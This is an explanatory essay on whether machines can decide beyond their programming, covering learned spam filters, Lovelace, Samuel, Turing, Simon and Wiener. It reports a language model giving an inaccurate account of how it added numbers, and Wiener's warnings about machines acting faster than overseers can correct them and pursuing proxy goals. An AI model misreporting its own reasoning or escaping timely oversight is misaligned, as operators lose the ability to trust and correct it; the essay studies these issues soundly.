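# Can Machines Make Decisions Beyond Their Programming? Tools, Agents, Intuition and Extrapolation

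## What "beyond its programming" can mean

The question of whether a machine can make decisions beyond its programming is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace discussed it in 1843, when she wrote about a calculating engine of gears and punched cards that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. For more than a century afterwards, "programming" meant a list of instructions that a person had written. For most of today's artificial intelligence systems, people instead write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, and those numbers determine most of what the system does.

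That change makes the old question harder to define, because it is no longer obvious what counts as the programming. The words "beyond" and "decision" were never very clear either. The question also matters in practice, because engineers, companies and regulators describe AI systems as tools, which hand their results to a person, or as agents, which act themselves. Disagreements about where to draw the line between the two are partly about what a machine can decide.

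### Written programs and learned systems

The older way to build a junk filter for an office's email is to write rules. A programmer writes a rule that sends any message containing the word "prize" to the junk folder if the sender isn't in the address book, then adds more rules as complaints come in. Anyone who can read the programming language can look up why a message went to junk.

The newer approach starts from examples. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission's non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, use a spam filter to explain supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the system learns patterns from them and uses those patterns to sort new mail.

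A toy version needs only three facts about each message: whether it contains the word "prize" (1 or 0), whether the sender is in the address book (1 or 0), and how many links it has. The filter multiplies each fact by a number, its weight, and adds the results to a constant to get a score s:

s = −2 + (3 × prize) − (4 × known sender) + (0.5 × links)

A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability of spam. A stranger's message with the word "prize" and two links scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, so it goes to junk. A colleague's note with one link scores −5.5, or a probability of about 0.004.

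Nobody chose the 3, the −4 or the 0.5. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the filter on a labelled message, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a person had labelled the "prize" message as legitimate (a school raffle, say), the filter's answer would have been too high by 0.88. With a step size of 0.1, the procedure subtracts 0.1 × 0.88 × 2 from the weight on links and half that amount from each of the "prize" weight and the constant. It leaves the address-book weight unchanged because the sender was not in the address book. The filter's answer for the same message is now 0.81. After thousands of messages, the weights settle.

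The weights and the constant are the filter's parameters, and a system whose behaviour depends mainly on such numbers is a learned system. Its makers wrote the formula, the rule for adjusting the weights and the code that runs both. They also set the training specification, which is the data or environment the system learns from and the score that training has to improve. For the filter, this is a set of labelled emails and a measure of error; for a robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error, a workbench and a reward; and for a language model, a large amount of text in which the next word serves as the right answer. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The list of junk-mail rules that a programmer writes is also a policy.

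The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy gave the contrast its best-known names in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Software 1.0 means explicit instructions in languages such as Python and C++, and Software 2.0 means the weights of a neural network, a learned system made of many layers of sums similar to the one above. No human writes the weights because there are so many, but they are still software. *Wasted large language models* (2026) describes a large language model as essentially a set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output.

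"Programming" can be read widely or narrowly. The wide reading includes a trained system's parameters, so hardly anything the system did could count as going beyond its programming. The narrow reading covers only the instructions that people wrote, including the training procedure, and is more useful because it leaves the question open. European law makes a similar but not identical distinction. The AI Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", yet the European Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although human experts supplied their knowledge by hand. The Commission also excludes learned systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting the average.

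### Four senses of "beyond"

The claim that the spam filter has gone beyond its programming could mean that it acted against its code. For example, the code sends any message with a sum above 0.5 to junk, but a message with a sum of 0.88 landed in the inbox. Computers occasionally do this, for instance when a failing memory chip flips a digit in a stored weight, but nobody would call such a fault a decision. An ordinary bug doesn't count as acting against the code, since the computer is carrying out exactly what somebody wrote.

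Learning does not change this. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents are a new way to organise computation, but still grants that a trained model in use is a fixed function of its parameters. A spam filter may keep learning after the office installs it, adjusting its weights whenever a user moves a message out of the junk folder, but it does so by an update rule that a person wrote. The same is true of a program that picks at random, because its code determines when it calls the random number generator.

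More often people mean that the machine did something its makers did not foresee. If the filter uses ten thousand features instead of three, its makers may find that it relies heavily on the hour of sending, or on a stray double space after the greeting, which none of them would have thought to write a rule about. How much they can foresee depends on how specific the prediction is. They cannot say how the filter will classify a particular future message, but they know it will answer "spam" or "not spam". It also depends on how much they know about the filter. Reading through the weights first would have made them less surprised without changing the filter's behavior.

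Large systems have produced better-documented surprises. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own language models. The researchers expected the model to write the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, but they found candidate rhymes active inside it before the line began. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

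The same researchers asked how the model adds 36 and 59, though nobody had given it a method for addition. They found two computations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts. The interventions on the rhyme are stronger evidence, because changing the supposed plan changed the line.

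There is also reason to expect some designs to go beyond their programming more than others. Foster arranges systems on a scale that runs from a fixed procedure, to a policy with adjustable parameters, to a planner, to a system that works out its course of action as it goes. With each step, more of the behaviour is determined during use rather than during design. The makers of a fixed policy can inspect its rule before they release it, even if its effects are complicated. At the far end of the scale, the plan does not exist before release, so the makers can only test the system that will generate it.

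"Beyond its programming" can also mean beyond the training data, though this sense doesn't apply to a hand-written program, which has none. The learned filter goes beyond its training data loosely every working day, since hardly any incoming message is an exact copy of one in the training set. Behaviour on inputs that were not in training is called generalisation, whether the output is right or wrong, and people build such filters to handle new messages. Harder cases arise when the mail itself changes, for example when the office opens a branch in Lisbon and half the messages are in Portuguese, or when spammers stop writing "prize". This kind of difference between the situations in training and the situations in use is called a distribution shift.

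Sometimes an input lies outside the range of the training data, and generalising to it is called extrapolation. Suppose no message in training had more than six links, and a colleague sends round a reading list with forty. The score is −2 − 4 + 20 = 14, and the filter puts the chance of spam at over 99.999 per cent. It applies the same formula to any number of links, with no check for whether the number is unusual. Researchers disagree about what "range" should mean when a system has thousands of features.

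"Beyond its programming" can also mean beyond what the makers intended, as when the filter loses the reading list. This can happen even with familiar inputs. Suppose the staff who labelled the training emails marked newsletters they had signed up for as spam because they had grown tired of them. The filter then junks newsletters. This meets the training specification, and the training data contain many such cases, but the makers wanted to stop fraud and rubbish and leave subscriptions alone.

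The European Commission allows for this gap by distinguishing a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. It adds that some objectives are implicit: nobody states them, but they may arise from the training data, and an observer can deduce them from the system's behaviour. Better labels would help with the newsletters but would not close the gap completely. Many different sets of weights can fit the same examples equally well, which is called underspecification, so the examples alone don't determine which set the makers wanted.

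Unforeseen and unintended behavior are easy to confuse, but a machine's behavior can be one without being the other. A filter may catch a new kind of fraud in a way its makers never foresaw, and they will be delighted. If a filter loses one honest message in a thousand, its makers didn't want that, but they very likely foresaw it and released the filter anyway.

### Decisions in a weak and a strong sense

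In a weak sense, a system makes a decision when it selects one option by some evaluation. The filter does this with a sum and a threshold, and a thermostat does it with a temperature. The European Commission uses roughly this sense. It describes decisions as conclusions or choices that a system makes, and treats a recommendation as a decision once it is applied automatically. The filter makes a recommendation if it labels a message "probably spam" and leaves it in the inbox, and a decision if it moves the message to junk. It computes the same sum either way, but the recommendation takes effect only if a person acts on it.

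In a strong sense, a system decides only when it selects an option for its own reasons or goals. This is much closer to what people mean when they say that a judge or a surgeon decided something. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites two definitions of agency that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave in 1995. The weak one requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely response to the surroundings and some initiative towards goals. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and a decision in the strong sense seems to need at least some of these. Bent coins the word "agenticness" to grade AI systems without taking a view on agency in the philosophical sense.

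"Own" could mean that a goal inside the system guides the selection, whoever put it there. A stricter reading is that nobody gave the system the goal. An assistant that books the cheapest flight because its user asked it to might meet the first condition but would fail the second.

In the weak sense of "decision", whether the filter makes decisions beyond its programming depends on what "beyond" means. It doesn't make decisions against its code unless it malfunctions. It makes decisions every day about messages that were not in its training data, occasionally on grounds its makers did not foresee, and sometimes with results they did not intend. In the strong sense, the toy filter is no longer a useful example, because it is hard to say what its own reasons would be. The argument is then about larger systems, where people disagree. Two people can therefore give opposite answers about the same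 machine and both be right, because they mean different things by "decision" or "beyond".

### Tools and agents

As a first definition, a tool is a system that returns results for a person to act on. An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) explains that engineers also use "tool" for the software through which an agent acts, such as a function that fetches a web page or clicks a button. "Software tool" is a less ambiguous name for this second kind.

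The same set of parameters can serve as a tool or as part of an agent. A language model that drafts a reply for someone to read and send is a tool. If the same model runs in a loop with access to the mailbox, a record of what it has done so far, and an instruction to clear the backlog by Friday, the whole system is an agent by most definitions.

Definitions of an agent differ in how much else they include. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a spam filter that moves mail. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) observes that the word, in its most basic sense, covers anything that does anything. Foster's definition is near the narrow end. It excludes a language model that keeps no memory between requests, and would also exclude the spam filter, because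 the filter's policy is fixed before any message arrives. Formal theories of agency try to define the term more exactly.

Companies already use their own definitions of AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two current ones. OpenAI describes agents by what they do for the customer, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition concerns how the system works internally, with a language model directing its own process and its own use of software tools. Lassiter and Bent note that the label can apply to a system that merely calls a software tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, or one that adapts its behaviour over time, although each needs a different kind of test.

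Some of this confusion affects users. In a study that Lassiter and Bent cite, people hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and by Bent's account it more or less has. A company's use of the word to sell a product is therefore weak evidence about what the product does, and no evidence that it decides anything in the strong sense.

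People sometimes look to intuition or extrapolation for a firmer line between tools and agents, but on simple definitions of each, the toy spam filter does both. Intuition, in a sense that could apply to a machine, is a fast judgement from learned patterns, made without stepping through alternatives. A chess player who sees the right move at a glance is using intuition, unlike a chess program that works through the possible moves and replies one by one. The filter fits this definition because it judges each message in a single pass. Extrapolation means giving answers beyond the range of the examples a system learned from, and a system that copes there seems less like a tool of the people who chose the examples. The filter extrapolated when it gave a confident answer about the reading list with forty links.

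## The view that a machine does only what was put into it

The oldest answer is that machines cannot make decisions beyond their programming. On this view, a machine's results may be new to its readers and better than anything they could have produced, but those results all follow from instructions that somebody supplied.

### Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine

Babbage lectured on his Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and the military engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French two years later. Lovelace translated it and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. Her translation and notes appeared as Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843). *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* treats her notes as the main record of what the unfinished engine could have done.

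Note A compares the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add. A person had to work out the first few values of a table before the Difference Engine could extend it. The Analytical Engine could also subtract, multiply and divide, in whatever order its punched cards laid down. Babbage took the idea of the cards from the Jacquard loom, which used them to weave patterns. The engine's cards specified the operations but not the numbers, and Lovelace wrote that they "compel the mechanism to act accordingly". The office spam filter would fit this arrangement quite well, with the scoring formula and the rule for adjusting the weights on the cards, and the weights as numbers on the engine's columns.

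Lovelace did not think this made the engine trivial. Its users had to know which operations to perform, but not what the results would be. She thought it might even compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. She also accepted that its results could be wrong if the cards carried the wrong instructions.

Lovelace's best-known remark comes in Note G, which also contains what people now call the first computer program. The passage, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), opens with a warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow an analysis but cannot anticipate a mathematical truth. In the less often cited continuation, which Libarynth's *the analytical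 engine* quotes, she expects the engine to influence science indirectly, because mathematicians who rearranged their formulas to suit it would see their subject in a new light.

In *Setting the Stage*, Bringsjord and Ferrucci turn the remark into a short argument. Creating something requires originating something. Computers originate nothing, because they only do what people program them to do. So computers cannot create anything. The argument depends mostly on the second step. It is not obvious that a remark about hand-punched cards still holds for a machine that adjusts its own numbers, though one of the people who argued most firmly that it does had built such a machine.

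### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that 8 or 10 hours of playing time was enough for a computer to learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program.

To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty to follow captures. It scored the position at the end of each line by how good it was for the program, then worked backwards, assuming that the program would always choose the highest score and the opponent the lowest.

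The score was a weighted sum, like the spam filter's. Its dominant term was piece advantage, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel also supplied 38 other terms, which measured features of the board that might be related to winning, such as mobility. The program used 16 of these terms at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. Samuel did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt.

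Samuel relied on the fact that a score is more trustworthy after the program has looked further ahead, so nobody had to label positions with the right answer, the way the office staff labelled their emails. The program scored the position on the board, played on, and at its next turn compared that score with a new one it got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the first score had been too low, so the terms that had raised it deserved more weight and the terms that had lowered it deserved less.

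An example with two terms and invented numbers shows the arithmetic of his first version. Both sides have equal pieces, so piece advantage adds nothing. Mobility is +3 with a weight of 8, and control of the centre is −2 with a weight of 2, so the position scores 24 − 4 = 20. At the next turn, looking ahead gives a score of 29, so delta is 29 − 20 = +9.

For each term, the program keeps a running figure, between −1 and 1, for how well the sign of the term's contribution has agreed with the sign of delta. Early in a term's use, the figure moves a sixteenth of the way towards 1 when the signs agree and towards −1 when they don't. If the figure starts at 0.5 for mobility and 0.25 for the centre, and the signs agree only for mobility, mobility rises to 0.53 and the centre falls to 0.17. The program then resets the weights from the ratio of the two figures. The ratio was 2, so the mobility weight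 was 2², or four times, the centre weight. The ratio is now just over 3, so the mobility weight becomes 2³, or eight times, the centre weight. Mobility keeps its weight of 8, the centre drops to 1, and the same position would now score 22, slightly closer to 29.

For practice games, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck. A term that had ranked last eight times went to the end of the reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it.

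The first series of 28 games began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms at equal weights. Alpha won three of the first seven games but played extremely poorly. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs who tried the machine found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the standard of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made the adjustments more cautious, and in a second series Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six. Its opponent was Beta, an earlier version of the same player, so the results are better evidence of whether the weights were improving than of how the program would do against people. Samuel reported in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much improved version still could not outplay checker masters.

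He had also tried plain memorising, in which the program stored some 53,000 positions with their scores. That version soon imitated master play in the opening. The version that adjusted its weights never learned to play conventionally. It developed a style that no one had taught it, with weak openings and a good middle game.

### Why Samuel denied the program a will

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers. Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put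 in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

His checkers program illustrates what he meant. The 1959 paper describes the lesser terms in the score as intermediate goals, which matter because they tend to lead to the larger ones. If the program came to favour mobility, that was because mobility tended to go with better scores later, and Samuel had defined "better" by fixing the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand. With the sign reversed, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. Samuel called that sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

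Samuel could not have left the piece-advantage term for the program to learn. The learning procedure favours a score that agrees with later scores, and a score that counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly but have nothing to do with good play. Samuel noted that forcing piece advantage into the sum prevents this. He ran into a related problem with the memorising version. With two kings against one, almost every move still leads to a win eventually, so the program had no basis for choosing the moves that got there. Several early attempts at learning failed until he gave it what he called a sense of direction, a small penalty on more distant wins.

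The program learned its skill by playing, but Samuel gave it its aim, and changing one sign would have turned the same learning toward the opposite aim. This is strong evidence for his view, at least about this program. Samuel could point to the term that held the aim. In a neural network, the score that training improves is usually used during training and is not a term in the finished system, so nobody can identify the system's aim in the same way or check it by flipping a sign.

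A programmer could also write rules by which a machine changes its own aims. Samuel replied to such suggestions that a machine cannot do these things until someone has instructed it how to proceed, which leads to a regress. Suppose the checkers program could replace its aim of piece advantage with another, such as finishing with as many kings as possible. It would need a rule for choosing between aims, and someone would have to supply that rule. If the program could revise this rule too, it would need another rule for making revisions. However many levels a programmer adds, the top one always comes from outside the machine, and on Samuel's account every aim below it is derived.

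This seems right but incomplete. A program has to start from something it did not choose, but a high-level rule may determine very little about the program's lower-level aims. A person could easily write the rule "Adopt whichever aim went with the most wins in the last thousand games", but which aim the program adopts would depend almost entirely on the games. Samuel's idea of a derived intention covers both this case and the case where the programmer could have named the aim in advance, and most of the disagreement is about whether the two should count as the same.

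The regress applies to people as well. A child doesn't choose the dispositions with which she makes her first choices. Samuel was aware of this difficulty, and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He evidently expected readers to reject both. Many philosophers would take a third option, compatibilism, which holds that people really do have wills even if everything in their brains happens according to physical law. They can't use the regress to rule out a will in a machine, because it would also rule out wills in people.

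Samuel maintained his position against Wiener for decades. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on an earlier paper, from 1952, in which Wiener himself had written that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will. Samuel criticised that paper for underrating what computers would be able to do, and he also called Wiener's later fears of automation "largely unjustified". He saw no tension between the two judgements, because he had never based his denial that machines have a will on any limit to their skill.

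### The Lovelace Test

If skill doesn't show that a machine has originated something, it is fair to ask what would. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed an answer. They were dissatisfied with the Turing Test, which a machine passes if questioners cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. In their view it encourages trickery, and the people who build the contestants know perfectly well that they have only fooled somebody. Their alternative looks at the relation between a machine and its designer. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions. An artificial agent *a*, designed by *h*, passes if and only if:

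1. *a* produces an output *o*;
2. *a* produces *o* by processes that it can repeat, which excludes a hardware fluke;
3. *h*, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources as *h*, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

The wording of the third condition stops a machine from passing merely because its designer is careless or has forgotten how it works. It also distinguishes being surprised by a machine from being unable to explain what it did. In 1950 Turing answered Lovelace partly by pointing out that machines often surprise people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord and his colleagues thought this reply relied on a superficial kind of surprise, which people feel because they were not clever or careful enough. Samuel's program, for example, fails the test because he could print out the weights and follow the sums, even though he could not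 have predicted all its moves.

Whether a trained neural network could pass depends on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to give the training data, the training procedure and every multiplication that led to the output, the makers of even a very large network could explain its output, given enough time. Riedl reports a similar objection, that whoever had the resources to build a system can eventually explain what it does, even if it learns, because they can work out what data it would have needed. On this reading no machine can pass, so we learn nothing about a particular machine from its failure.

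An explanation could instead mean an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the system produced this output and not another. On that reading, many networks already pass the test. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, could trace only a fraction of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a large enough spam filter would pass too, and few people would credit it with originating anything. An unchanged network could also pass this year and fail next year because its makers had found a better way to trace what happens inside it. The test therefore measures how much the makers know, which is useful but a poor guide to where an idea came from.

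Riedl proposed a replacement that drops the third condition. A human judge names a type of work and a set of constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the demand is realistic for an average person. The machine passes if the judge is satisfied, and further rounds add more constraints. This test is much easier to run, but it tests ability, so a machine could pass it without contradicting Samuel's view.

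The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more basic difficulty, which is that people originate something in nearly every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the circumstances. If that counts as origination, Bringsjord and his colleagues have not shown that a computer can't do it. If it doesn't, they need a definition that demands more than ordinary speech but that ordinary people can still meet, and the Lovelace Test does not supply one.

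### Defenders in the period of language models

Language models have at least forced defenders of this view to say more exactly what they are denying. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B both passed a version of the test in which each questioner spoke to a person and a machine. Both models had been prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, and they did not pass reliably without that prompt. The paper discusses how much of the behaviour should be credited to the model and how much to the people who wrote the prompt. It compares the models with ELIZA, an early chatbot with hand-written rules, which questioners took for the human 23 per cent of the time and whose successes can be credited to its programmers. Someone who shares Samuel's opinion could correctly say that the programmer intended the persona and that the conversation was derived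 from it, though the prompt did not contain the conversation.

The engineer Robert J. Marks is one of the more persistent defenders of this view. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, he admits that the answers of computer programs sometimes surprise him but says that they "always result from their programming". For him the question is whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. Similar arguments continue to appear in outlets linked to the Discovery Institute, an American organisation best known for promoting intelligent design. An article on its site Mind Matters describes language models as tools that extend what people can do, and says that only humans can turn knowledge into something new. The host of Intelligent Design the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* grants that language models have passed the Turing Test, at least in a rudimentary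 way, and recommends the Lovelace Test as a test of creativity. The institute's commitment to human uniqueness goes well beyond computing, so its support is weak evidence of what people who study these systems think. Fung, in *Against Machine Originality*, a term paper for a philosophy course at Simon Fraser University, defends Lovelace's objection against Turing's replies and extends it to ChatGPT.

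Samuel granted in 1959 that machines can have superior skill, Marks grants that they can produce surprising results, and the podcast host grants that they can converse convincingly. But these writers deny that a machine originates anything or has intentions of its own. Their view does not depend on machines being bad at anything, so another impressive result will not refute it.

Their main reason is still the one Marks gives. On the wide reading of "programming", which includes the trained parameters, it is true by definition. On the narrow reading, Marks has to add, as Samuel did, that the parameters are derived from the instructions that people wrote. But they are also derived from the training data, which for a language model is an enormous quantity of text, mostly by people who were not giving orders to a machine. Perhaps everything that comes out of the model was put into it, but much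 of that input was not instructions.

This makes Samuel's version of the view easier to defend today than Lovelace's. She wrote that the engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Nobody knows how to write out orders for holding a fluent conversation in English, which is largely why we train networks to do it.

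## The view that learning machines go beyond what their makers foresaw

People on the other side rarely deny that a machine's behaviour follows from its program and training, but they argue that this matters much less than it seems to, because the people who write or train a program know only a small part of what follows from it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had made most of this argument by 1950, nine years before Samuel published his checkers results.

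### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines of her own day and had not ruled out one that could learn. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with the right program it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, then the Analytical Engine could too, given enough storage and speed. This argument shows that Lovelace's evidence could not settle the question, although it does not establish that any digital computer can learn.

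Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. His question shows that a definition of originality strict enough to exclude every machine may exclude people too, but it doesn't show that machines originate anything.

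Turing preferred a testable version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That is fair, but it does not show how much credit the machine deserves.

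Turing's best reply was that people, especially philosophers and mathematicians, wrongly assume that a mind has all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. A puzzle he used elsewhere in the paper shows why this is wrong. The task is to find the number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone who can add and multiply already knows enough to solve it, but most people have to search before they find 81.

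The fallacy was still common in the 1960s. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) granted that a computer can compare, assess and judge, but added, as a limit, that its conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". Turing could have accepted this, because a logical consequence may be one that nobody has worked out yet. For example, every theorem in geometry follows from the axioms, but we still credit the person who proves it.

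This is a good answer to the argument that the programmer must already know whatever the machine produces, but it doesn't address Samuel's claim about where his program's aims came from.

### The child machine

Turing's other answer to Lovelace was a plan for a machine that people would teach, since programming it entirely by hand would take too long. He guessed that a machine would need to store about a billion binary digits to hold a conversation, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they never had to discard any work.

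In 1950 Turing proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Turing had tried this with one machine and taught it a few things. He considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success, so the proposal had very little evidence behind it.

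Turing pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, people aimed to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing thought that once they gave up this aim, it was strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The spam filter's makers are in much the same position as the teacher he described.

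Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He replied that learning changes only less fundamental rules, which are valid for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which legislators can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the procedure for passing them stays the same. This gives Samuel the premise his regress needs, that the machine has a top-level rule it did not choose, but he and Turing disagreed about how much follows from it.

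Turing was less sure whether a taught machine could go on to have ideas of its own. He compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering a pile of nuclear fuel. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds return less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, but did not claim to know. The comparison is only suggestive, and Turing himself described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

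### Simon on what follows from being programmed

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the best-known short statement of this view. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) accepted as obvious and true that computers can do only what people program them to do, but added that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) reprints the passage but attributes it only to a well-known researcher.

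One such implication is that a programmed machine must behave rigidly and repetitively. Simon replied that a program's behaviour can depend heavily on the task and on signs of progress, and that a program can diagnose its own failures and change itself to do better. People also infer that a computer cannot be more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can predict what it will do. Creative Computing objects that both inferences overestimate the programmer. Somebody who can write general rules for adapting to circumstances may have no idea where they lead after millions of operations, which he could not carry out in his head.

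In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1960), the MIT mathematician Marvin Minsky explained how this happens in practice. He agreed that a computer can do "in a sense, only what it is told to do", but people can tell it to search for an answer they don't know, as long as they have a way to check whether a proposed answer is right. For example, a few lines of code can try every number from 50 upwards and stop at the first one that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The program will stop at 81, which the programmer may not have known beforehand.

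Trying every possibility works only for small problems. Minsky estimated that a full search of checkers involves about 10^40 move choices, and a full search of chess about 10^120. A useful program therefore has to use what it finds along the way to decide where to look next. One method is hill-climbing, in which the program makes small changes, keeps the ones that improve a score, and repeats. Training a neural network is a form of hill-climbing that makes small changes to the weights. Minsky warned that the method often fails on hard problems, because most small changes don't affect the score and the program wanders. He did not think any one simple mechanism would produce general intelligence.

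The computer scientist Bertram Raphael (1977) later repeated Simon's point. He wrote that a computer always follows its instructions exactly, but that this is "not a real restriction" on how intelligent it can be. These remarks are mostly about ability, so they should not be read as a reply to Samuel as well. In Simon's description, the goals come with the task, and the program's achievement is finding its own way to reach them.

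### Wiener's argument about speed and control

Wiener wrote for a public that was watching automation spread quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Many people took comfort in the idea that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it. Wiener thought they also concluded from this that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing. He rejected both ideas, arguing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

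He begins his argument about danger by conceding that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand every part of the behaviour of any machine they build. But they may need much longer to understand it than the machine needs to act, so their criticism may come too late to be useful, as when a driver reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

An off switch is not enough either. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, pointed out that people guide their actions by comparing what is happening with what they want. He gave the example of patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine can have the power to stop it but no way of knowing that they should.

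Suppose a large company lets its spam filter delete messages outright. At six on a Friday evening the filter starts deleting 600 legitimate messages an hour, and by the time the staff come in at nine on Monday, it has deleted 37,800. Any of the staff could have switched it off over the weekend, and an engineer may well explain by Tuesday exactly what went wrong.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it. His more serious example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for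 winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what its instructions require, without any originality. Wiener's safety argument therefore holds even if Samuel was right that machines have no will and that their aims come from their programmers. A machine runs the instructions its programmer wrote, which can differ from what he wants. Samuel gave no reason in his account of machine intentions to think that this difference is always small.

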